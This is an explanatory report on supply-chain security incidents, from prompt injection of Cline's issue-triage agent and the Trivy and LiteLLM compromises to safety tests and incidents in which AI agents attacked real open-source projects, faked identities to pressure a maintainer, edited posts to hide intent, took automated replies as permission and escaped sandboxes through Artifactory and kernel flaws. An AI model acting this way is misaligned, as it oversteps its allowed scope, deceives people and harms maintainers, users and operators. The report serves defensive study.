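Cline's users report problems by opening issues, which are public posts on the project's GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers set up an AI agent, Claude, to sort and answer them. For each new issue, the pipeline started Claude with the issue's title in its prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore put text into the prompt of an agent that could run commands on the build machine.

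This exposed the pipeline to prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. A model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's text together and cannot reliably tell them apart. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) calls such an arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning command-line access.

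Adnan Khan, the researcher who had posted about the Nx flaw, discovered the problem in late December and later published it in *Clinejection* under his username, adnanthekhan. He tested the first part of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude followed the instructions in his issue title every time, installing a package whose install script ran before Claude could inspect the code.

The agent's job had few permissions. It could read the source code and write to issues, and the only secret it could access directly was the Claude API key. However, it could also write to the cache used by the job that published Cline's nightly build, a test version released every day. GitHub didn't let jobs overwrite cache entries, but it deleted old entries to free space, and any job could then create new ones under the same names. In November 2025, GitHub had started deleting entries as soon as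 a cache exceeded its limit, instead of once a day, which made tampering much quicker. The next nightly build would load the tampered files and run them with access to Cline's publishing tokens.

Each token that Cline used to publish nightly test versions could also publish a normal release. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline published its test and normal versions from the same account. On npm, it used one package for both. Cline's pipeline required a maintainer to approve normal releases, but someone who held a token could upload a release without using the pipeline.

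### From the warning to the unauthorized release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up several times, including with a message to Cline's chief executive, but the flaw remained until he made it public on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its tokens.

The next day, someone anonymously contacted Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. But staff had deleted the wrong npm token, leaving the exposed one active. They had checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't display the exposed one.

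At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and an added install script, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that version 2.3.0 was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

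Rizwan describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project and the actual harm as low. That seems right, but whoever published Cline 2.3.0 could have added a script that stole users' credentials.

It is tempting to tell this as one continuous attack, starting with a malicious issue and ending with a malicious release. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) does so, stating that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The accounts by Khan and Cline support only some of the links:

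| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an issue could make the agent run commands | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, and Cline's own account | Confirmed |
| The agent's job could tamper with the nightly build through the cache | Khan and Cline both explain how, but Khan tested only the earlier step | Accepted by both |
| Somebody tampered with the cache before 9 February | Unusual failures in nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February, of a kind that Khan's own research tool leaves behind | Likely |
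| That person got in through an issue | Khan calls this the most obvious route, but says the actual one is unclear | Unconfirmed |
| The token that Cline failed to revoke published version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Confirmed |
| The same person tampered with the cache and published 2.3.0 | Khan presumes so | Unconfirmed |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is more cautious than Snyk and says that someone "reportedly" exploited the agent. Prompt injection is still the best explanation, because the flaw had been open for weeks and other researchers had publicly described the same mistake. But the incident is not a proven case of attackers using prompt injection to hijack a software release.

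Cline's repairs didn't depend on the answer to that question. Cline stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials and gave up long-lived npm tokens. Any future agent will have read access but won't be able to run commands.

### How the Trivy compromise reached LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that developers run in their pipelines to look for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw proposed a change to Trivy. Trivy's pipeline ran the proposed code with the project's credentials before anyone had accepted the change. Plerion (2026) describes the account as a bot running Claude Opus 4.5. StepSecurity quotes the bot's description of itself as autonomously searching for weak pipelines and testing attacks on them.

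The attack yielded a token with extensive rights over the project. Trivy's maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but the attacker kept some access. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that the maintainers didn't revoke all the credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, during which someone with a token that still worked could have stolen the new secrets. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) considers it highly likely that the attacker simply reused the original stolen token.

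On 19 March, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub action, and every tag of a second action, to malicious code. They also released a malicious version of the scanner itself. They copied the original authors' names, dates and messages onto the false commits, so the history looked normal at a glance. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to each poisoned tag. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which locked the malicious code in place. The malware ran before the real scan, which then finished as usual, so the results showed no sign of the attack.

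The attackers went on to other projects over the following week. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* gives the times for Trivy, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives those for LiteLLM and telnyx, a telephony library:

| Malicious release | First available (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Tags of Trivy's main action | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| Tags of Trivy's setup action | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
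| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 27 March | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Aqua Security says the Trivy team contained the first attack by 20:38 on 19 March. But the main action's tags still pointed to malicious code for another nine hours, and three days later the attackers published the container images. On 23 March, according to Akamai (2026), the attackers also pushed malicious updates to KICS, a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx, apparently using credentials they had stolen earlier.

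LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that three weaknesses made this dangerous: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived tokens for publishing releases, and LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version. They believe that a malicious Trivy read the tokens during a scan and that the attackers then used one to upload the two LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was unaffected.

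LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a competitor to GitHub's build service, so the moved tags on Trivy's GitHub actions were probably not involved in this theft. Installing a program without pinning its version carries the same risk as using a movable tag.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the company believes the attack was linked to Trivy and has hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Akamai reports that the LiteLLM releases contained the same credential-stealing program as the Trivy attack. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says the attackers left similar taunts in both cases, signed by TeamPCP, the group that used the npm worm in May. Anyone can copy a taunt, though, and Aqua Security warns that the group's name in the malware could be a false flag. The timing is more persuasive evidence of a link, because malicious versions of Trivy that stole exactly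 this kind of token were circulating less than a week before somebody used LiteLLM's.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the code for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program loaded that code. Willison (2026) notes that installing 1.82.8 was enough for the malware to run. That version contained a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts in the environment where the package is installed, even if the program being started doesn't use LiteLLM.

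Developers can tell the package manager not to run install scripts. That setting doesn't stop a startup file, because the installer only copies the file into place. The malware then runs every time the developer starts a test, a code formatter or even pip in that environment. A company that installs its packages on a machine without secrets could still lose its keys later, when it moves the environment to a server and starts the application with real credentials.

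On an infected computer, the malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to install itself on every machine there.

A bug exposed the malware, which started a second Python process to do its work. That process ran the startup file again and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of resources. An engineer's laptop at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, froze with 11,000 processes running. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the engineer hadn't installed LiteLLM deliberately. A plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, depended on it and had downloaded the new version six minutes after its release. The engineer's own project was safe because it required an older version.

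After restarting the laptop, the engineer asked the coding agent Claude Code to find out what had happened. In the transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, Claude first said the strange processes were not malware and blamed a runaway Claude Code session. Later it blamed an editor update. The engineer kept asking, and at 11:40, about half an hour into the investigation, Claude found the startup file. At 11:58 the engineer confirmed that PyPI was still serving the file and wrote to PyPI's security team.

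FutureSearch takes this as evidence that AI tools help developers without security training to raise the alarm. That is fair, since the engineer got from a frozen laptop to a correct diagnosis in under an hour. But somebody who had trusted Claude's first answer would have gone back to work on an infected machine. (The engineer later reopened Cursor, which triggered the malicious package again.)

#### How long and how many

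Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46, but PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is almost certainly right. PyPI dates the first report it received to 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, when FutureSearch's engineer had just downloaded a fresh copy. PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later.

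The shorter window also explains a lower download count. According to Willison, FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, while PyPI reports more than 119,000 over the whole period. The higher figure is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,700, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs were taking whatever version was newest. This estimate depends on traffic having been normal that morning. The number of infected machines is unknown because one pipeline can download the same package many times.

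Many of these users, like the engineer with the Cursor plugin, had probably never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and the version requirements of 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had pinned every package in it to a specific version.

### Trusting text and trusting a tool

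Cline's pipeline acted on text from strangers, while LiteLLM's ran a scanner that its developers had chosen. Cline's mistake is easier to correct, because an agent that sorts bug reports can work without a command line. A scanner has to run on the build machine to be useful, and it may have to read all of a project's code.

After learning that their credentials were exposed, Cline and Trivy both announced that they had replaced them, but some of the exposed access still worked. Outsiders used it to publish an unauthorized release of Cline eight days later and malicious versions of Trivy 18 days later. Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. This test would probably have caught Cline's error, but it wouldn't have been enough for Trivy if the attacker stole new secrets during the replacement. A project can prevent that only by revoking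 all the old credentials before it creates new ones.

#### Does a scanner make a pipeline safer?

Developers add scanners to pipelines to find known vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. But a scanner is also third-party software, with its own dependencies and pipeline. If it runs in an environment that holds a publishing token, anyone who compromises the scanner can publish the project's next release. Scanners are attractive targets because of this access and because so many pipelines run them. Attackers compromised two scanners within four days in March.

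A scan was also unlikely to reveal the problem. Trivy looks for already reported vulnerabilities, and nobody had reported its own malicious version when it came out. Even if Trivy could recognise malware, an attacker who controlled the scanner could control what it reported.

The scanner probably made LiteLLM's old pipeline less secure. It might have found some outdated packages, but it appears to have led to the company losing control of its releases. The same scanner would be worth running on a separate machine, since it needs to read the project's code and package list but doesn't need to publish anything. Dholakia and Jaff are now dividing their pipeline into four isolated environments, including one only for security scans. A compromised scanner there could still hide a vulnerability or copy private source code, but it could no longer read the publishing tokens.

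The separation has to include caches. Cline's agent also had no publishing token, but it could still have reached one through the cache files it shared with the nightly build.

Pinning the scanner's version would have helped LiteLLM too. OSV lists Trivy 0.69.3 as safe, so a pipeline pinned to that version would not have downloaded 0.69.4. Somebody then has to decide when to update, and may update to a malicious version before anyone has reported it. Developers who use the scanner as a GitHub action should pin it to a commit hash, as PyPI and Aqua Security both recommend, because the attacker moved existing version tags, some of them several years old.

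## How often models attack software supplies without being asked

The people who attacked Cline and LiteLLM intended to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked their models only to solve security exercises, but the models attacked real package services and companies in the process. It is hard to tell from those incidents how often a model will do this. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, one more than it had disclosed in July. A useful rate counts only runs in which the model had both a motive and an opportunity to attack. A first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and many of those runs presumably gave the model no reason to attack anyone.

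### 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK's AISI accidentally measured how often agents take unauthorised actions against real targets. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to break into, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking. According to AISI's August 2026 incident report, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

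In the most serious incident, a supply-chain attack, Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

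These actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, which is 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in a single run, which is 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Mythos 5's nine runs were not nine separate attacks, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left on GitHub.

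Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The 44 clean runs count slightly against this view because those models worked under the same conditions, but those models may have been less capable, and 44 runs is a small number. OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed any.

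### A hundred simulated scenarios

AISI then built a test for this behaviour, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise with an internet connection apparently left on by mistake. The agent usually starts with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed. The summary lists possible next steps, none of which is a supply-chain attack. Another AI model simulates the result of every command, so nothing the agent does reaches a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, with the cyber classifiers off and a limit of 200 turns.

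GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

Souly and colleagues count a run if the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, whether the simulated maintainer accepted the code or blocked it. The figures therefore measure attempts, although Help Net Security describes them as completed attacks. They probably undercount attempts, because many runs ended while the agent was still trying to create an account. However, AISI had told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore a rate for situations that favour the behaviour, and an ordinary hacking test might give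 a much lower one.

In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, which reduced attacks to 4 of 49 runs. That is still a high rate (8%) for something the operator had just ruled out.

In 82% of runs in the same ten scenarios, Astra first requested permission for a specific action. No human was available, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. An operator could presumably reduce this by having the software automatically refuse any request to go beyond the task, although that wouldn't help with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never requested permission.

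### Starting an attack and continuing one

AISI also investigated its July incident by restarting Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious change. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers edited the summary from which the model resumed. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. From then on, they simulated everything the model did.

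With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. As in Anthropic's reruns, a direct prohibition prevented far more attacks than evidence that the target was real.

Six other models that could be compared faced the same situation. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. GPT-5.5 had never attacked in the September test, probably because a model there had to think of the attack itself, whereas here it took over when the attack was nearly ready. A model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one that another agent has prepared, which matters wherever agents share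 files or hand work to each other.

Anthropic's replication of its PyPI incident produced higher rates than AISI's September test. The replication was a simulated capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

| Test | Environment | What counted | Result |
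|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Live internet | Any unauthorised action against real people or organisations | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35. Five other models: 0 of 44 |
| AISI, September 2026 | Simulation, starting after failed attempts | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%. GPT-5.5: 0% |
| AISI, incident follow-up | Simulation, starting just before the attack | Continuing the attack | Mythos 5: every run with 16 additions, 3 of 25 with a ban as well |
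| Anthropic, PyPI replication | Simulation, no permitted solution | A severely harmful action | Mythos 5: about 80%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the models, though comparisons within a row are safer. Mythos 5 alone scores 12%, 21%, 80% and 100%, depending on where the run starts, what the instructions forbid and what the researchers count. Opus 5's 30% and Astra's 29.2% are close, but they come from different exercises and count different acts.

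### Tasks that nobody can solve

Agents seem more likely to look for a forbidden route when they can't find a permitted one. OpenAI's July test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 were about 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Some of that difference may arise because stuck agents keep working, so they have longer to write messages than agents that solve their task and stop. Discussing a task is also different from attacking somebody over it. But the agent that first probed OpenAI's package server, in May, was stuck on an impossible task.

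AISI also found that, in a number of its July runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this pushed models towards breaking the rules, but says it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Testers can check that each task has a permitted solution, and AISI now does more of this. They can't fully remove the problem, because a test of maximum ability has to include tasks that current models fail. The set of such tasks also keeps changing. For example, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra finished AISI's hardest cyber range in all 11 runs that went to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. AISI ran that test without internet access.

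### Does the model think it's real?

A model that recognises a simulation may behave worse than it would in reality because it expects no consequences, or better because it suspects that someone is testing it. There is evidence of both. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all in AISI's follow-up, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test.

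Convincing simulations are getting harder to build. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. By September, Astra was finding mistakes in AISI's simulation. AISI left Astra out of the restart experiment because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be trustworthy.

This is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the behaviour should still be taken seriously. Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated when it attacked real people in July. A model that can make that mistake on the real internet is still a risk, even if it attacks only when it believes nothing is real.

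### Ordinary use

AISI ran its two tests with the cyber classifiers off, and the models in OpenAI's incident also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI reports that its production harness and system prompt reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is the largest reduction in any of these tests, but OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards. The result suggests that a company that removes the production setup to measure a model's full ability should expect far more attacks than its customers would see.

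OpenAI's tests reverse AISI's ranking. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of ordinary deployment in which Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73. One of Astra's flags was for extracting a service's credential and using it to read Slack messages.

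Both rankings can be right, because Astra may be more careful than Sol in an office and more willing, or more able, to mount a long attack when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. AISI's result is the relevant one for a company that runs hacking exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

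Attacks can also occur during routine work. Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's exercises, set up a fictional firm whose agents did jobs such as document research and backup maintenance. In some situations, the agents started hacking without being asked.

### Small rates over many runs

If a model attacks in 1% of a company's runs, 10,000 runs produce about 100 attempts. If maintainers, registries and network controls stop 99% of those, about one still succeeds.

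If Astra's 29.2% rate applied to all 10,000 runs, there would be 2,920 attempts, and a hundredfold reduction would leave about 29. These figures only illustrate the scale, since OpenAI didn't measure its reduction on AISI's scenarios. Keeping the expected number of attempts in 10,000 runs to one or fewer would require a rate of 0.01% or lower.

Showing that a model almost never attacks takes a very large test. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no attack in *n* independent runs is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at about 300 runs. So 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but they don't rule out a rate of 0.5%, at which a company would still face about 50 attempts in 10,000 runs. Supporting a rate below 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs, all in situations where the model had a reason to attack and didn't realise it was being tested.

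## Repairing unknown and known flaws: Artifactory and the Linux kernel

An agent that tries to leave its sandbox needs a weakness to exploit, and operators can repair weaknesses even if they can't make every model trustworthy. How they should repair a weakness depends on who already knows about it. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in Artifactory that JFrog apparently didn't know about. They also exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on OpenAI's servers. That flaw had been public for more than two weeks, and anyone could download a working exploit.

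### Unknown to whom?

An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one that the people who must fix it don't know about, though others may. Agents used Artifactory's token flaw to become administrators on 26 June, when JFrog and OpenAI apparently did not know about it. OpenAI reported it to JFrog on 6 July, but JFrog's other customers still did not know. On 27 July JFrog announced a batch of flaws, which both customers and attackers could then read about.

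Between 6 and 27 July, JFrog knew about the token flaw, but customers who had not heard of it were no better off than before.

The exposure window is the time when an attacker could exploit a flaw on a particular machine. If attackers find the flaw first, the window includes the time from discovery to report, from report to fix, and from fix to installation. For a known flaw with a patch, only the time from fix to installation remains, and the operator largely controls its length.

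### Nine days with the token flaw

JFrog's advisory for CVE-2026-65616 describes a faulty signature check that lets an ordinary user obtain an administrator token. This closely matches the flaw in OpenAI's account, but neither document links the two, so the match is an inference. CVE-2026-65617 looks like the flaw in the handling of Ruby packages, but that match is also an inference. OpenAI identifies CVE-2026-66384 as the flaw behind the swapped container image.

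| Flaw | CVE | Agents' first known use | OpenAI closed the route | JFrog's advisory | From first use to advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token function | CVE-2026-65616 (inferred) | 26 June | 6 July | 27 July | 31 days |
| Image cache | CVE-2026-66384 | 9 July | 20 July | 12 August | 34 days |
| Ruby packages | CVE-2026-65617 (inferred) | 13 July | 20 July | 27 July | 14 days |

About ten days passed between the token flaw's first use and OpenAI's report of it, and another 21 between the report and the advisory. The 34 days for the image-cache flaw are harder to divide this way because OpenAI gives no separate date for reporting it.

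OpenAI's own exposure to the token flaw was shorter, because it blocked the faulty function without waiting for JFrog. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents first used the flaw at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, and the rebuilt server came online with the function blocked at 01:16 on 6 July. The whole window lasted nine days and five hours. The repair took up less than five and a half hours of that, or about 2%. (The server had already failed late on 4 July, so agents lost their access somewhat earlier.)

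Responding twice as fast would have saved less than three hours, whereas stopping the run after the alert of 27 June could have saved OpenAI about eight days. With an unknown flaw, the operator has no patch to install and no advisory to read, so most of the window may pass before anyone realises the flaw exists.

### Fixes that came before their announcements

A vendor can release a fix before publishing the advisory for it. JFrog lists 7.146.27 as the version that repaired the token flaw, but most of the other flaws it announced that day required 7.146.34, a later version in the same series. Some customers therefore probably had the token fix before JFrog announced the flaw.

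The order of fix and announcement is clearer for CVE-2026-69106, which let users tamper with cached package metadata. JFrog fixed it in version 7.146.28 and announced it on 12 August. The later 7.146.34 was available by 27 July, so the fix came at least 16 days before the advisory. For CVE-2026-65618, a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, the gap was probably several months. According to JFrog's *Artifactory 7.133.3 Self-Managed* (2026), version 7.133.3 came out on 22 January. JFrog fixed the flaw in 7.133.6 and announced it on 27 July, when the series had already reached 7.133.27.

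A vendor may hold back the details of a flaw so that customers can upgrade before attackers learn about it. But an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed. Capable models should make this quicker, and CISA (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and its exploitation. If the vendor doesn't say that a release fixes a security flaw, careful operators who upgrade only for security reasons will also skip it.

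OpenAI's report doesn't give the version of Artifactory that its agents attacked. An ordinary upgrade might have removed one of the flaws before the agents found it, but the public record doesn't contain enough information to tell.

JFrog has since tried a compromise. Its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* states that two versions released on 26 October fix several high-severity problems, but JFrog is withholding the CVE numbers until it finishes its disclosure review. Customers know that they should upgrade, but they can't tell whether the flaws affect functions they use or what to look for in their logs.

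### 43 advisories in 33 days

JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026. Its table has eight for the whole of 2024 and none dated 2025. The new ones came in four batches:

| Date | Advisories | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 August | 25 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| 25 August | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
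| 28 August | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in advisories is not good evidence that Artifactory got worse, because people and models were searching it for flaws much harder than before. Three of the eight advisories from 2024 were critical, compared with one of the 43 new ones, and a more thorough search would tend to find more of the less serious flaws. Some of the new advisories describe flaws that JFrog had fixed earlier.

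Six of the 43 concern SSRF, the type of flaw that let agents reach the internet through the server. Most are in the code for a particular package format or tool, such as Cargo (for the Rust language), CocoaPods (for Apple software), Ansible and Terraform. OpenAI hasn't matched its agents' requests to any of these CVEs. Still, they show that an operator gains little by repairing one such flaw in a server that has to fetch files in so many ways.

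The last advisory was the most serious. It covers CVE-2026-82329, an authentication flaw that, in Artifactory's default configuration, could let someone without a login become an administrator. The attacker only needs network access to the server. At an AI company that gives its sandboxes access to a package proxy, every agent would have that access. JFrog doesn't connect this flaw with the OpenAI incident.

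JFrog fixed its own cloud service and issued patches for six release series. It also offered a workaround for customers who couldn't upgrade quickly. They could add a new random secret of the kind Artifactory's services use to register with one another, then restart the service that checks it, so that the server would accept only their own keys.

Customers using the 7.161 series needed security upgrades on 27 July and on 12, 25 and 28 August. Even a customer who installed each upgrade on the day it came out would have had a critical flaw throughout that period, because the 27 July version still contained the image-cache flaw that agents had used on 9 July, and the 25 August version still contained CVE-2026-82329.

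### The kernel flaw with a public exploit

Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, so code in one container that takes control of the kernel can take over the machine and its other containers. CVE-2026-53362 made this possible because Linux set aside too little memory when assembling certain network packets and could write past the end of it. Developers fix such a flaw by correcting the size calculation so that the kernel reserves enough memory.

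Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) dates from 1 July, and Red Hat had begun releasing fixes for its version of Linux by 6 July. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reports that a researcher published a working demonstration of the flaw on 4 July and that a matching flaw followed on 16 July.

On 19 July, 18 days after Red Hat's bulletin and 15 days after the demonstration, OpenAI's agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a vulnerable kernel. They downloaded the public exploit, adapted it, and used it to escape an Artifactory container and take control of the host machine.

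OpenAI doesn't explain why the machine was still vulnerable. The kernel's developers had a fix, but companies usually get their kernels from a Linux distributor or cloud provider, which has to prepare its own update. That update may not have been available yet, or OpenAI may not have installed it. Even an installed update takes effect only after a restart, unless the operator uses a special tool to patch the running kernel. Restarting a package server interrupts every sandbox that depends on it, so operators have a reason to delay it.

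Fixing a known flaw is mostly administrative work. An operator needs an inventory of its machines and their software, a way to decide what to patch first, and a check that the patched version is running. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* lists the first safe version in each of five kernel series. However, a kernel with a lower version number may already include the fix, because distributors often add fixes to older kernels without moving to the newer series.

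Patching the kernel would have blocked this route but would not have prevented everything that happened that day. According to OpenAI's timestamps, agents stole build-pipeline tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets more than an hour before they took over the machine through the kernel.

### CISA's deadlines

Few organisations can patch everything at once. Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, cites Verizon figures indicating that organisations fully repaired a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the year before, when they repaired 38%. Organisations need a way to decide what to patch first, and severity scores are a poor guide, as the medium rating of the image-cache flaw shows.

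On 10 June 2026, CISA gave US federal civilian agencies a new set of rules, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies must answer four questions about each vulnerability:

- Can the public internet reach the affected system?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's KEV catalog of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

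CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions, and agencies answer the first themselves. According to Tenable, the directive sorts the 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no answers into five levels of urgency. At the most urgent level, agencies must patch within three days and carry out forensic triage, a check for signs that somebody broke in before the patch. Tenable reads this level as covering any flaw in the KEV catalog that gives total control, even on a system the public can't reach. Agencies may defer work on low-risk flaws.

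The deadlines count calendar days, so the fix for a flaw listed on a Friday can be due on Monday. According to IANS's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), these deadlines are shorter than those of most mature companies, and the directive is vague about what forensic triage involves. IANS expects agencies to search logs for known signs of an attack.

The directive doesn't bind private AI companies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't apply directly even to federal contractors, though CISA has told agencies to review their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, will require matching rules by 7 December. CISA's acting director has urged everyone else to adopt similar practices, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive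 on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

#### Would the rules have helped OpenAI?

The kernel flaw entered the KEV catalog on 27 August, with a deadline of 30 August. AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) reproduces both dates from CISA's data, and Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-53362* gives the same listing date. OpenAI's agents had exploited the flaw 39 days before the listing. (OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and that may be what prompted CISA to add the flaw.)

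A company that followed the directive voluntarily would therefore have had no three-day deadline for this flaw in July. This wasn't a mistake by CISA, because its list of exploited vulnerabilities can include a flaw only after somebody has exploited it and CISA has found out. The directive can't set a deadline for flaws that nobody has reported.

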